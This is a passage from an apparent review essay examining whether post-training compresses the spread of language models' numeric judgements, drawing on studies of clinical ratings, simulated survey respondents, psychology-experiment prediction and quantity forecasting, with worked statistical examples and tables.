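Base models follow instructions poorly, so their varied scores may be largely random, and averaging can make that randomness look like a reasonable distribution. Sato and colleagues partly acknowledge this weakness in the comparison.

If a model ignores the text and writes a random digit from 0 to 9, its individual scores have an SD of 2.87. Averages of ten such scores have a mean of 4.5 and an SD of 0.91. Their excess kurtosis is only −0.12, because averaging independent draws from one distribution divides its excess kurtosis by the number of draws. The averages therefore form a smooth, nearly normal curve, even though they contain no information about the texts.

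The base models' excess kurtosis was between −1 and 1 in 66 of the 76 comparisons. On the three grammar datasets, the Mistral base model had values of 0.34, 0.14 and 0.08, and its correlations with the human scores were 0.03, −0.01 and 0.03. Random digits would produce about the same figures, so tuning removed no useful variety from this model. Other base models clearly responded to the texts. The Qwen base model reached a correlation of 0.74 on Romanian, close to its tuned version's 0.78.

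Averaging can reverse which model's scores have the wider spread. In this constructed example, the tuned model's average scores differ twice as much between texts as the base model's do, and its repeated scores for one text vary much less.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| SD of real differences between texts | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| SD of repeated scores for one text | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| SD across texts, one draw each | 2.55 | 1.04 |
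| SD across texts, averages of ten draws | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Tuning seems to cut the spread of scores by more than half when each text's score is a single draw, but to increase it slightly when each score is the average of ten draws. The tuned model distinguishes the texts better in both cases.

The published tables contain no standard deviations, so readers cannot tell which of these patterns the four real models followed. The researchers deliberately chose kurtosis over variance to detect concentration on particular values rather than overall narrowness. Their results are good evidence that tuned models often concentrate their scores on particular values, but they don't show whether the scores are compressed, which would require an SD ratio and a calibration slope.

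If a base model continues the prompt with "85", as if the scale ran to 100, the cleaning rule changes the answer to 9. Some of the base models' variety may also come from this rule, if they make this mistake more often than tuned models do. The range in the prompt affects tuned models too, and changing it altered both their clustering and their accuracy.

### PTSD severity and the diagnostic cut-off

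Compression matters more when people act on a score only if it passes a threshold. The PTSD Checklist, the questionnaire that Kaliosis and colleagues used as their standard, has 17 questions answered from 1 to 5, so totals run from 17 to 85. A common cut-off for a probable diagnosis is 44. The researchers warn that models that predict numbers tend to shrink the variance, so their predictions may rarely reach such a cut-off even when they rank people well.

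A constructed example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose patients' true totals follow a normal distribution with a mean of 34 and an SD of 10. About 16% of the totals exceed 44. A well-calibrated model whose predictions correlate with the totals at 0.5 has predictions with an SD of 5, and only 2.3% of those exceed 44. If compression halves that SD to 2.5, about 3 in 100,000 predictions exceed 44.

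Most of the shortfall appears even with the first model, whose predictions are correctly scaled. Its prediction for a patient is an average over all patients with similar interviews, and few groups of similar patients average more than 44. Stretching the predictions until 16% of them pass the cut-off would correct the count but raise the average error. A clinic could instead lower the cut-off to 39, which would select 16% of patients under the first model. A patient with a well-calibrated prediction of 39 has about a 28% chance of a true total above 44. For the compressed model, a cut-off of 36.5 selects the same people.

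In the real interviews, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the questionnaire totals at 0.44 when the prompt contained no examples. The ideal SD ratio is therefore also about 0.44, so well-calibrated estimates would have less than half the spread of the questionnaire totals. The interviews limit how accurately any rater can estimate these totals. On a subset of 187 interviews, two trained human raters agreed almost perfectly (intraclass correlation of 0.96), but their ratings correlated with the patients' own answers at only 0.44. GPT-5's estimates correlated with those answers at 0.59 on the same subset.

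Kaliosis and colleagues describe the shrinkage as a general tendency and attribute it to regularisation, a family of training techniques that discourage extreme fits to the data. This explanation would apply even without preference or safety tuning. Their main results don't include the SD of each model's estimates, so it is unclear how compressed the PTSD scores are. Rescaling the estimates to the patients' mean and SD reduced the average error for most models but increased it for GPT-5. Rescaling changes both the mean and the spread, so a lower error doesn't show that the original spread was too small.

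The study includes a base-model control for one model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the comparison covers correlation and average error, not spread.

Another of its findings may help explain how compression can arise in a total score. When the best open-weight setup scored four groups of symptoms separately, its scores correlated with one another at 0.53 on average, while the patients' own scores correlated at 0.71. Totals vary less when their parts are less correlated. Even if each of the four scores had the right SD, and all four SDs were equal, the total would have only 91% of the right SD. This shortfall would come from treating the symptoms as more independent than they are, and could occur even if the model didn't favour any particular number.

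Compressed scores can still be useful for ranking patients. The quarter of patients with the highest GPT-5 estimates accounted for about half of the group's spending on mental healthcare at the next visit, roughly a year later. That result depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were half as far from the average.

### Depression ratings that depend on the model

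A model's scores can also be too high or too low overall. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) examined how much the choice of model and request affects ratings of the same interview. The study combined 11 open-weight models with five wordings of the request, two versions of the transcript, and different answer formats and scoring methods. Each of the resulting 880 "raters" scored 189 interviews. The study compared these scores with results from the PHQ-8, an eight-symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, where 10 or more is a positive screen for depression.

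Lin split the variance of the scores into sources. The analysis used the 330 raters that rated each of eight symptoms by averaging the model's probability distribution, then added up the ratings. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance. Another 15.8% came from differences in how models responded to the answer formats (digits, letters, or the same letters in reverse order). Stable differences between patients accounted for 10.5%. In a second set of 86 interviews, the choice of model accounted for 26.2% and stable differences between patients for 13.0%.

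These percentages do not measure compression. A model that rates everyone six points too high adds to the variance between models, but the gaps between its patients can still be exactly right. Within a single rater, such offsets disappear and all the remaining variance is between patients. The sources that involve patients add up to 31% of the total variance, and the 10.5% is the part that stays the same across raters. So only about a third of the variance between patients in a typical rater's scores is shared across raters. The rest depends on which model someone chose and how they asked.

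Pooling scores from several models would therefore produce a lot of spread, most of it unrelated to the patients. A researcher who compared the SD of the 11 models' pooled scores with the questionnaire's SD might find no compression, even if each model's own scores were badly compressed.

The offsets determined how many patients a rater flagged. Across the 880 raters, the share flagged ranged from 0 to 100%, while 30.2% of patients screened positive by their own answers. In their typical setups, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B ranked patients almost equally well, with a 0.81 and 0.80 chance, respectively, of scoring a patient who screened positive above one who didn't. But out of 100 patients, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30 who screen positive, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

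Such offsets change more decisions when patients' scores lie close together near the cut-off. Near the middle of the range, each extra point of over-rating flagged another 13 people in 100. If a rater's scores are roughly normal, that rate corresponds to an SD of about 3 points across patients. With an SD of 6, one point would move only about 7 people in 100 across the cut-off.

Correcting the level doesn't make the raters agree about individuals. Lin had each of the more accurate raters select the same number of its highest-scoring patients, and two such raters still made different decisions about 18% of patients.

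The raters looked reliable by a conventional test, with a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 for the eight symptom ratings. But across raters, alpha had almost no relation to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.02). A model can base all eight ratings on one overall assessment of the patient, which makes them consistent even if the assessment is wrong. In the PTSD estimates, symptom groups were too weakly correlated, which is the opposite error, so language models don't make a single characteristic error on questionnaires of this kind.

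The study tested 11 instruction-tuned models and no base models, so it can't show whether post-training caused the offsets. The largest model had 21 billion parameters, and none of the models wrote out reasoning before answering. Larger models ranked patients better, but their scores were no closer to the right level.

### Personality scores

The personality scores in Ye and colleagues' study had SD ratios well below 1 but still varied too much for how little information they carried. The study has no base-model control.

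In another of its tests, the researchers wrote texts with four increasing levels of evidence for each of 109 traits and attitudes, and checked whether a model's score rose at every step. The three frontier models and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised their scores on 67 to 94% of the steps. When the researchers compared only low and high evidence, these models scored the high-evidence text higher in more than 96% of cases.

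Rounding to a few familiar values would produce this pattern. A model that uses only 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, can separate weak evidence from strong but has to give some neighbouring levels the same score. However, the published percentages do not distinguish ties from drops in score, so some of the failures may be real mistakes in ordering. Chiron, the researchers' fine-tuned model, raised its score on 99% of steps in questionnaires and 95% in narratives. It calculates a continuous score from its internal state instead of writing a number, so it almost never produces a tie. This difference in format may explain part of its advantage.

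The other test covers only one case, but it shows that collapse can increase the spread across cases. The researchers took an invented person's notes and replaced three disorganised habits with organised ones, one at a time. After each change, the models predicted how much the person would enjoy maintaining employee records, from 1 (dislike) to 5 (enjoy). The table gives each model's average prediction, calculated from its probabilities for the five answers.

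| Organised habits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 4.96 |
| Chiron | 2.26 | 2.87 | 3.57 | 4.35 |

To average 4.96, Qwen must have put at least 96% of its probability on 5, and to average 1.12, at least 88% on 1. Its distribution for each version of the notes has therefore almost completely collapsed. But its four predictions have an SD of 1.65, about twice Chiron's 0.78, because its favoured answer jumps from one end of the scale to the other. Nobody can check the predictions, since the person doesn't exist, though it seems unlikely that a third tidy habit would turn a strong dislike into a strong liking.

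## Simulated survey answers and human behaviour

Silicon sampling uses a language model in place of human survey respondents, so the model's answers should vary as much as people's answers do. This makes surveys a stricter test of spread than essay grades or symptom scores. Large public surveys also give researchers thousands of real answers to compare with the simulated ones.

### Opinions that vary too little

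Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, reported early on that simulated opinions vary less than real ones. They took 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Study and told ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to answer as people with the same age, sex, education, income, party and other characteristics. The model rated each person's feelings towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), usually 30 times per person.

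The average simulated ratings were close to the survey's, but the individual ratings varied less. The simulated ratings were also misleading about who holds which opinions. When Bisbee and colleagues regressed them on people's characteristics, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the real survey, and 32% of these had the opposite sign.

For most of their analysis, Bisbee and colleagues averaged the 30 simulated answers for each person, which removes nearly all the variation among answers to the same prompt. Real respondents answered once, so only the individual simulated answers, which the researchers used to calculate uncertainty, allow a fair comparison.

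The study cannot show whether post-training caused the narrowness. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and the researchers repeated parts of the work only with GPT-4 and Falcon-40B-Instruct, which are also tuned. The distribution of answers to one prompt also changed between April and July 2023, after OpenAI updated the model, so the spread measured in one version of a model may not hold for the next.

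### A newer model and a Singaporean survey

GPT-5.4, released three years later, has the same problem. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) gave it 14 demographic characteristics for each of 2,012 people in Singapore's part of the World Values Survey. They simulated each person 30 times at a temperature of 1. The model answered eight questions about immigration, scored from 0 to 2, and 19 about whether acts such as theft or divorce are justifiable, scored from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They split the questions across several calls in "slow" sampling and put them all in one call in "fast" sampling.

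With both fast and slow sampling, the simulated answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on all 27 questions. The reduction on each question was almost the same in both modes, so splitting the survey into separate calls was not the cause.

Lam and colleagues report that the simulated samples retained 24% of the human dispersion in slow mode and 23% in fast mode. These figures are ratios of standard deviations, averaged across the questions, although they sometimes call them retained variance. Squaring the ratios before averaging gives a retained variance of about 10%. The slow-mode average includes eight questions with a standard deviation of zero, on which GPT-5.4 gave the same answer for all 60,360 simulated respondents. Without them, it is 34%.

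The table shows some of the slow-mode results.

| Question | Human mean | Model mean | Human SD | Model SD | SD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft (1–10) | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Benefits fraud (1–10) | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Immigrants fill important jobs (0–2) | 1.24 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Death penalty (1–10) | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Divorce (1–10) | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 | 0.43 |
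| Homosexuality (1–10) | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 | 0.70 |

The collapse makes individual answers about theft only slightly less accurate, because most Singaporeans also say that theft is never justifiable, but it hides real disagreement about benefits fraud. The collapsed answers are at the bottom of the scale for fraud, at the top for immigrants' jobs and near the middle for the death penalty, so a general preference for moderate answers cannot explain them.

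Lam and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to simulate survey respondents, and an SD ratio of 0.24 is far too low for that task. It might be about right for best guesses, since demographic facts explain little of the variation in people's views on divorce or the death penalty. GPT-5.4 spread its answers fairly widely when Jang and colleagues asked it for random numbers, so the collapse depends on the task.

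The associations between simulated answers to different questions also differed from those between people's answers. They were weaker on immigration and slightly stronger on ethics. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that simulated workplace answers were too consistent, and the Singaporean results suggest that this error depends on the subject of the questions.

### Spread in the wrong place

An SD ratio close to 1 doesn't guarantee a good simulation, because the variation may come from the wrong source. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini a description of each person's attributes, including country and personal values, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with that person's own.

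They then measured how much of the variance the persona explained. For real people it was 19%, and the other 81% was variation among people who fit the same description. For the models it was about 70%. The table is in units of the human variance. The total, the remainder and the SD ratio are approximate values derived from the published figures.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
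| Variance explained by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Remaining variance | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| SD ratio | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The models exaggerated the differences between types of people and left out most of the differences among people of the same type. Gemini's SD ratio was almost right despite these errors, so the ratio alone is not enough to detect them. A survey researcher who used the models' answers would greatly overestimate how well values and nationality predict opinions.

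The simulated answers correlated with the matching person's real answers at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Dividing these correlations by the SD ratios gives calibration slopes of about 0.3, so the answers varied about three times too much for predictions of individual answers. A check for compression alone would not detect this error, because the answers varied too little for a simulation.

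Repeating the same prompt did not reproduce the variation between individuals. In a repeat experiment, variation between runs was only 12% of the variance in people's answers that the persona does not explain. Varying the prompt between calls, or asking for the whole distribution of answers at once, may give different results.

Suchecki and Florès suggest that the models apply a simple rule to a few parts of the persona, usually those closest in meaning to the question. Withholding the three most influential attributes removed about half of the variation that the persona explained. The models' answers to the 15 questions varied along about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for human answers, which is also consistent with a simple rule. Suchecki and Florès consider RLHF a plausible contributor but say their evidence doesn't establish it as the cause. Both models are assistants,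 and the study has no base-model control.

Simulated respondents can also give the wrong combinations of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a point in space. Within demographic groups of Americans, they measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated respondent. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for distances between real people. A ratio of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another sample of people would.

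For six tuned models, the average ratio was between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the American National Election Study. A crude method that drew each answer independently from the real distribution for that question did better, with ratios of 1.16 and 1.25. Its answers had the right spread on each question, but each simulated person's answers were unrelated to one another. Some stronger models and longer prompts came close to this method or beat it, but none matched a statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between questions.

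The six models failed in different ways. Kumagae and Kaneko reversed the measurement and checked how far each simulated respondent was from the nearest real one. On the World Values Survey, Llama-3.3-70B had a ratio of 0.72, a pattern that resembles mode collapse because its simulated respondents stayed close to typical people and unusual people were missing. Qwen3.5-9B did not show this pattern on the election survey. Its ratio was 1.21, so some of its simulated respondents combined opinions in ways that hardly any real person did.

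### A test with refusal behaviour removed

None of these studies separates the effect of safety tuning from that of the rest of a model's training. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares three open-weight models with versions of them altered to remove refusal behaviour. If safety training compresses survey answers, the altered versions should give more varied answers.

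The real answers came from a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's elections of January 2024. For each person, the prompt gave five demographic facts and the person's answers to 28 questions, and the models predicted the answers to 14 others. The prompt also stated how the population as a whole had answered. The 14 questions covered subjects such as trust in political parties, the economy and whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. Between 593 and 610 people gave usable answers to each question.

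Ku and colleagues also trained two conventional models on about 960 of the respondents at a time and tested them on the others. One, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), used the same information about each person as the language models. The other, a logistic regression, used only the demographic facts. The table gives averages over the 14 questions.

| Method | Exact matches | SD ratio | Exact matches, refusal removed | SD ratio, refusal removed |
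|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 | 45.2% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 | 52.0% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 | 45.4% | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 | – | – |
| Logistic regression | 47.0% | 0.38 | – | – |
| Most common answer every time | 46.6% | 0 | – | – |

The conventional models had no preference or safety training, yet their predictions also varied less than the real answers. The logistic regression had the least information, and its predictions varied the least. Much of the apparent variance collapse in this survey would therefore occur with any predictor that has little information about each person.

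However, the random forest is an imperfect guide to the ideal spread. Ku and colleagues scored exact matches, so the forest presumably predicted each person's most likely answer instead of the average of their possible answers. Predictions of the most likely answer can be more or less spread out than the best predictions of the average.

Ku and colleagues suggest that language models may be preferable to the random forest where diversity across a population matters more than accuracy, because two of the three had higher SD ratios. But those two models also predicted individuals less accurately, so some of their extra spread was probably error. The paper does not report the correlations needed to calculate a calibration slope.

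The results differ widely between questions, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the SD ratios for six of the 14 questions, before refusal behaviour was removed.

| Question | gpt-oss | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 3 | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a strong leader who ignores parliament be good? | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Trust in political parties | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
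| Does the government waste tax money? | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Government's handling of COVID-19 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Liking for the Democratic Progressive Party | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Independence or unification | 1.24 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

For gpt-oss the ratio ranged from 0.32 to 1.24, so within the same prompt the model's answers were very compressed on one question and too varied on another. The random forest had the narrowest predictions of all on the question about a strong leader, which suggests that a person's other answers are weak predictors of that opinion, whatever the method. Predictions kept nearly all of the variation on questions closely tied to party loyalty.

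The language models did worst on the question about independence, the most politically sensitive in the survey. They matched 23.3% of answers on average, while the random forest matched 56.1%. Ku and colleagues offer safety-related hedging as a tentative explanation. Two of the three models gave answers that varied more than the real ones, which counts against the simplest form of hedging, in which a model picks answers near the middle of the scale. Even if gpt-oss had ranked everyone perfectly, its spread ratio of 1.24 would put its calibration slope at 0.81, so its predictions were certainly too spread out.

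Removing refusal behaviour widened the spread of answers in only one of the three models, whereas the safety-tuning explanation predicts a wider spread in all of them. The SD ratio rose slightly in gpt-oss, from 0.85 to 0.90, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma 3. Accuracy in gpt-oss also fell by 6.1 percentage points, so its wider spread did not reflect better knowledge of the respondents. On the independence question, accuracy fell from 28.2% to 18.6% in gpt-oss but rose from 12.0% to 18.5% in Gemma 3, so refusal behaviour may have distorted Gemma 3's answers to that question.

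This is useful evidence against the simple claim that safety training always compresses predictions. It is much weaker evidence about post-training as a whole, because the altered models kept their instruction tuning, their preference tuning and any other caution they had learned. A model that never refuses could still tend to give the typical answer. If the original models seldom refused these questions, the alteration may have had little relevant behaviour to remove. Altering a finished model can also damage it in other ways, which might explain the lower accuracy of gpt-oss. Ku and colleagues give no margin of error for the SD ratios, so a change as small as 0.05 could be due to chance.

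The prompts also included the proportion of people who chose each option. A model can copy those proportions and get an SD ratio near 1 without learning anything about individuals. This may partly explain why the Taiwanese ratios are so much higher than GPT-5.4's in the Singaporean survey, although the Taiwanese prompts also contained 28 of each person's answers. Every version of every model was given the same proportions, which may also have hidden differences in how widely the models would have spread their answers unaided. Repeating the test without the proportions, and with the original base models included, would be more informative.

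### Predicting what people do in experiments

The largest comparison of base and tuned models uses psychology experiments instead of surveys. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from 208,021 participants who gave about 25.9 million responses. The tasks include gambles, word judgements, economic games and moral dilemmas. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything one participant saw and did, in order. At each response, the language model assigns a probability to what the participant actually did.

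Binz and colleagues scored the models by negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p) over responses, where p is the probability that the model gave to the real response. Lower scores are better, and confident wrong predictions raise the score sharply. In a hypothetical example where 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a model that gives A a probability of 70% scores 0.61. A model that gives A 99% scores 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each option 50%.

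In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model predicted human responses better than its tuned version in almost every comparison. The average difference across experiments was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added vision. These differences were small but appeared in every type of experiment, and they were largest in reasoning tasks and tasks about language.

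The gap between instruction-tuned Qwen models and their base models has also grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Because the base models improved from one generation to the next, the wider gap doesn't mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones do. The generations also differ in too many ways for the trend to show which part of post-training is responsible.

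Mode collapse would produce a gap of this kind, because a tuned model that puts nearly all its probability on one response will score badly whenever people vary. Binz and colleagues tested whether this was the whole explanation by measuring accuracy, meaning how often the model's most probable response matched the person's. Both models in the constructed example have an accuracy of 70%, because sharpening a distribution doesn't change which response is most probable. Accuracy fell in the experiments with discrete choices, so tuning must have done more than make the models more deterministic.

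Tuning therefore changed which response the models gave the highest probability, and may also have changed their confidence. Binz and colleagues conclude that greater determinism is not the only cause of the gap, but their test does not show how much of the gap it explains. One way to find out would be to fit a temperature for each model to some of the human responses, then compare the models on the rest. Any remaining gap would come from something other than general overconfidence.

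Prompt format does not explain the gap either. The tuned models did even worse with their own chat formats than in the main comparison, which gave every model plain transcripts, a format that might seem to favour base models.

Giving the models facts about the participants, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, changed the scores by only −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, in both base and tuned models. Along with the European survey results, this suggests that a persona can change a model's answers a lot without making them much better predictions of an individual.

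Psych-201 provides good evidence, from more tasks than any other study covered here, that ordinary post-training makes models worse at predicting human behaviour. It is only indirect evidence of compressed variance in numeric predictions, because many of the responses are choices or words and the score combines errors of spread with errors of position. Post-training does not always make predictions of behaviour worse. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on some of the same collection, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

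### Other fine-tuning and questionnaire scores

Two studies of personality questionnaires show that fine-tuning can push the spread in either direction. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned several Llama and Gemma models and GPT-3.5 on about 2,100 personal essays by writers with known personality types. The models then answered a questionnaire as each of 32 types, one for every combination of high and low on the Big Five traits. The SD of the answers was about 15 to 33% lower after fine-tuning. On one version of the questionnaire, Llama-3.2-3B went from 1.86 to 1.40 on a scale from 1 to 5. (The table of results calls these figures variances. If that is right, the SDs fell by only about 8 to 18%.)

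Rajput and colleagues interpret the reduction as greater reliability. But the models answered at a temperature of 0, so the SD must come largely from differences between questions and between personality types, not from disagreement between repeated runs of one prompt. The 32 types are supposed to answer differently, so some of the lost spread may have been useful. The fine-tuned models were no more convincing as people, since no version reproduced all five traits for more than three of the 32 types.

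The study provides little evidence about preference or safety training. Its "pre-trained" models include GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an assistant, so it measures the effect of further training on essays. The researchers also tested uncensored versions of three models and found similar accuracy. But almost every model was about as accurate as random guessing, so that test could hardly have detected a difference, and it did not compare the spread of the answers.

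Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found the opposite change in GPT-4o after it was trained to write insecure code. Earlier research had shown that such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They had GPT-4o answer a 44-item personality questionnaire in 100 personas, ten times each, before and after the training. The share of ratings at either end of the 1–5 scale rose from 29.8% to 60.4%. In a control version trained on secure code, it was 27.1%.

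The paper's term for this is "persona-model collapse", but the spread of the answers increased. The differences between personas grew by 88%. The SD of repeated answers, calculated from the paper's measure of consistency, more than quadrupled, though it also more than doubled in the control. The collapse was in the model's use of the intermediate ratings. A measure of clustering might therefore record a collapse, while the SD would show greater spread.

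The insecure-code model behaves worse in general, but a second questionnaire, on moral values, makes it doubtful that its extreme ratings result from safety training coming undone. On that questionnaire, the share of GPT-4o's ratings at the ends of the scale rose from 19 to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. The secure-code model scored 95.7 out of 100 on a test of good behaviour, slightly above the original GPT-4o's 93.2, so more than half of the increase appeared without any measured loss of safety. On the first questionnaire, the same secure-code training had slightly reduced extreme ratings.

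## Forecasts of quantities and probabilities

A forecast can be right on average and still misstate how uncertain the outcome is. Forecasts test a model's stated uncertainty more directly than essay grades or survey answers do, because later events show whether its ranges and probabilities were overconfident. Evidence that post-training makes models worse at expressing uncertainty accurately goes back to 2023.

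### Early evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's base model and its RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions but differed in calibration. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, cite the report as evidence that RLHF degrades calibration on question-answering tasks.

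Later work found a similar loss of calibration in a smaller model and helped identify the training stage responsible. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 with two later versions, one after instruction tuning and one after both instruction tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and instruction tuning both use a proper loss function, which is lowest when the model's probabilities are accurate, whereas DPO does not. Both studies measured confidence in answers to questions, so their results may not carry over to forecasts of quantities.

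Gruver and colleagues tested forecasts of quantities with a method they call LLMTime. They write a series of past values as a string of digits and have the model continue it. They repeat this about 20 times to get a set of possible futures, then use the median as the best guess and the quantiles as the range. The method needs no instructions, so it suits base models.

Gruver and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA-2 typically forecast eight real time series less accurately than the base models of the same size. They scored the whole predicted distribution, using CRPS and the probability given to the true values. GPT-4 also did worse than the older GPT-3, but this comparison is much weaker because GPT-4 split numbers into tokens differently and they could not force it to write one digit at a time. They name both this problem and RLHF as likely causes.

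The LLaMA-2 result is a proper comparison of base and tuned models, but it does not show that the chat models' forecasts were too narrow, because CRPS also rises when a forecast is centred on the wrong value. The format, a bare string of digits, may also have put the chat models at a disadvantage.

### Forecasts that widen with capability

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found errors that look very different from compression. They compared 28 assistants' forecasts of quantities in FreeCiv, an open-source empire-building game. Each model read a report on a game in progress and gave five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for future values such as a civilisation's treasury or population. The researchers ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from standard benchmarks.

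At the shortest horizon, more capable models tended to make better forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy. At the longest horizon, they tended to make worse ones, with a correlation of −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The reversal appeared for the four quantities that often fall during a game, though only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. Accuracy on the two quantities that rarely or never fall still improved slightly with capability.

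Most of the problem came from the high quantiles. More capable models placed their 90% quantile higher, following the growth seen so far, while their 10% quantile stayed about the same, so the gap between the two widened. Merrill and colleagues describe this widening as one-sided, which fits their measles data, where only the upper half of the range widened significantly. In the game, however, the distance from the 10% quantile to the median grew almost as consistently as the distance from the median to the 90% quantile, presumably because the median also rose.

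To help isolate the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The models saw 60 days of rising case counts as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.62. On series that grew in a straight line and then dropped, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.61. An appendix contradicts the main text by describing this second relationship as null, but neither version has more capable models doing worse. A sudden drop is therefore not enough to cause the problem. The researchers did not test uninterrupted exponential growth, on which bold extrapolation would presumably do well.

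The table shows the same correlation for the simulated epidemics and four sets of real data, at long horizons. The last column shows how much this correlation changed when the prompt included a description of what the numbers were. The two columns come from slightly different sets of models, so adding them gives only a rough result.

| Series | Correlation, unlabelled numbers | Change when the prompt named the subject |
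|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | +0.24 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | +0.88 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from 2006 | −0.67 | +0.86 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | 0.00 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | −0.41 | +0.36 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew that the growth trend had broken. This selection penalises any forecaster who expects growth to continue, even one who would usually be right. The measles data are better evidence because they cover 1,339 seasons that were not selected for severity. In those data, the correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. Influenza, which rises less steeply, showed no reversal.

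Naming the subject helped most with COVID-19, where more capable models became better forecasters again. It made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models usually knew about the crises. When the researchers asked four models what had been happening in each country's economy, 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still predicted that the trend would continue. Its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

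### Too low for most cases, far too high for a few

The typical model's 90% quantile was too low. About 90% of outcomes should fall below that quantile, but on average across the models, only 61% did in the game at the longest horizon, and only 21% did for measles at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to the right coverage, which suggests that their ranges were not simply too wide.

Their average errors were still larger. Merrill and colleagues attribute this to the many routine cases in which the outcome fell well below the raised quantile. For measles, though, 79% of outcomes were above the average model's 90% quantile, so overshoots were a minority. An overshoot at that quantile is also penalized only a ninth as much per unit as an undershoot. A few enormous overshoots fit these figures better, and several of the more capable models had average errors above 100,000 cases.

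Scoring the same forecasts as answers to a yes-or-no question hides this problem. The usual measure for such questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the question is whether more than 500 people will fall ill, and 100 do. If one model assigns 100% probability to 1,000 cases and another assigns 100% to a million, both get the worst possible Brier score, 1, but their CRPS values are 900 and 999,900.

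For the four quantities that often fall, Merrill and colleagues converted the models' quantiles into probabilities of exceeding a threshold. More capable models did better when these forecasts were scored by the Brier score (correlation 0.50), but worse when they were scored by CRPS (correlation −0.51). Results for the yes-or-no events later in this section could therefore look quite different from results for quantities, even for the same model.

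### Llama 3.1 before and after post-training

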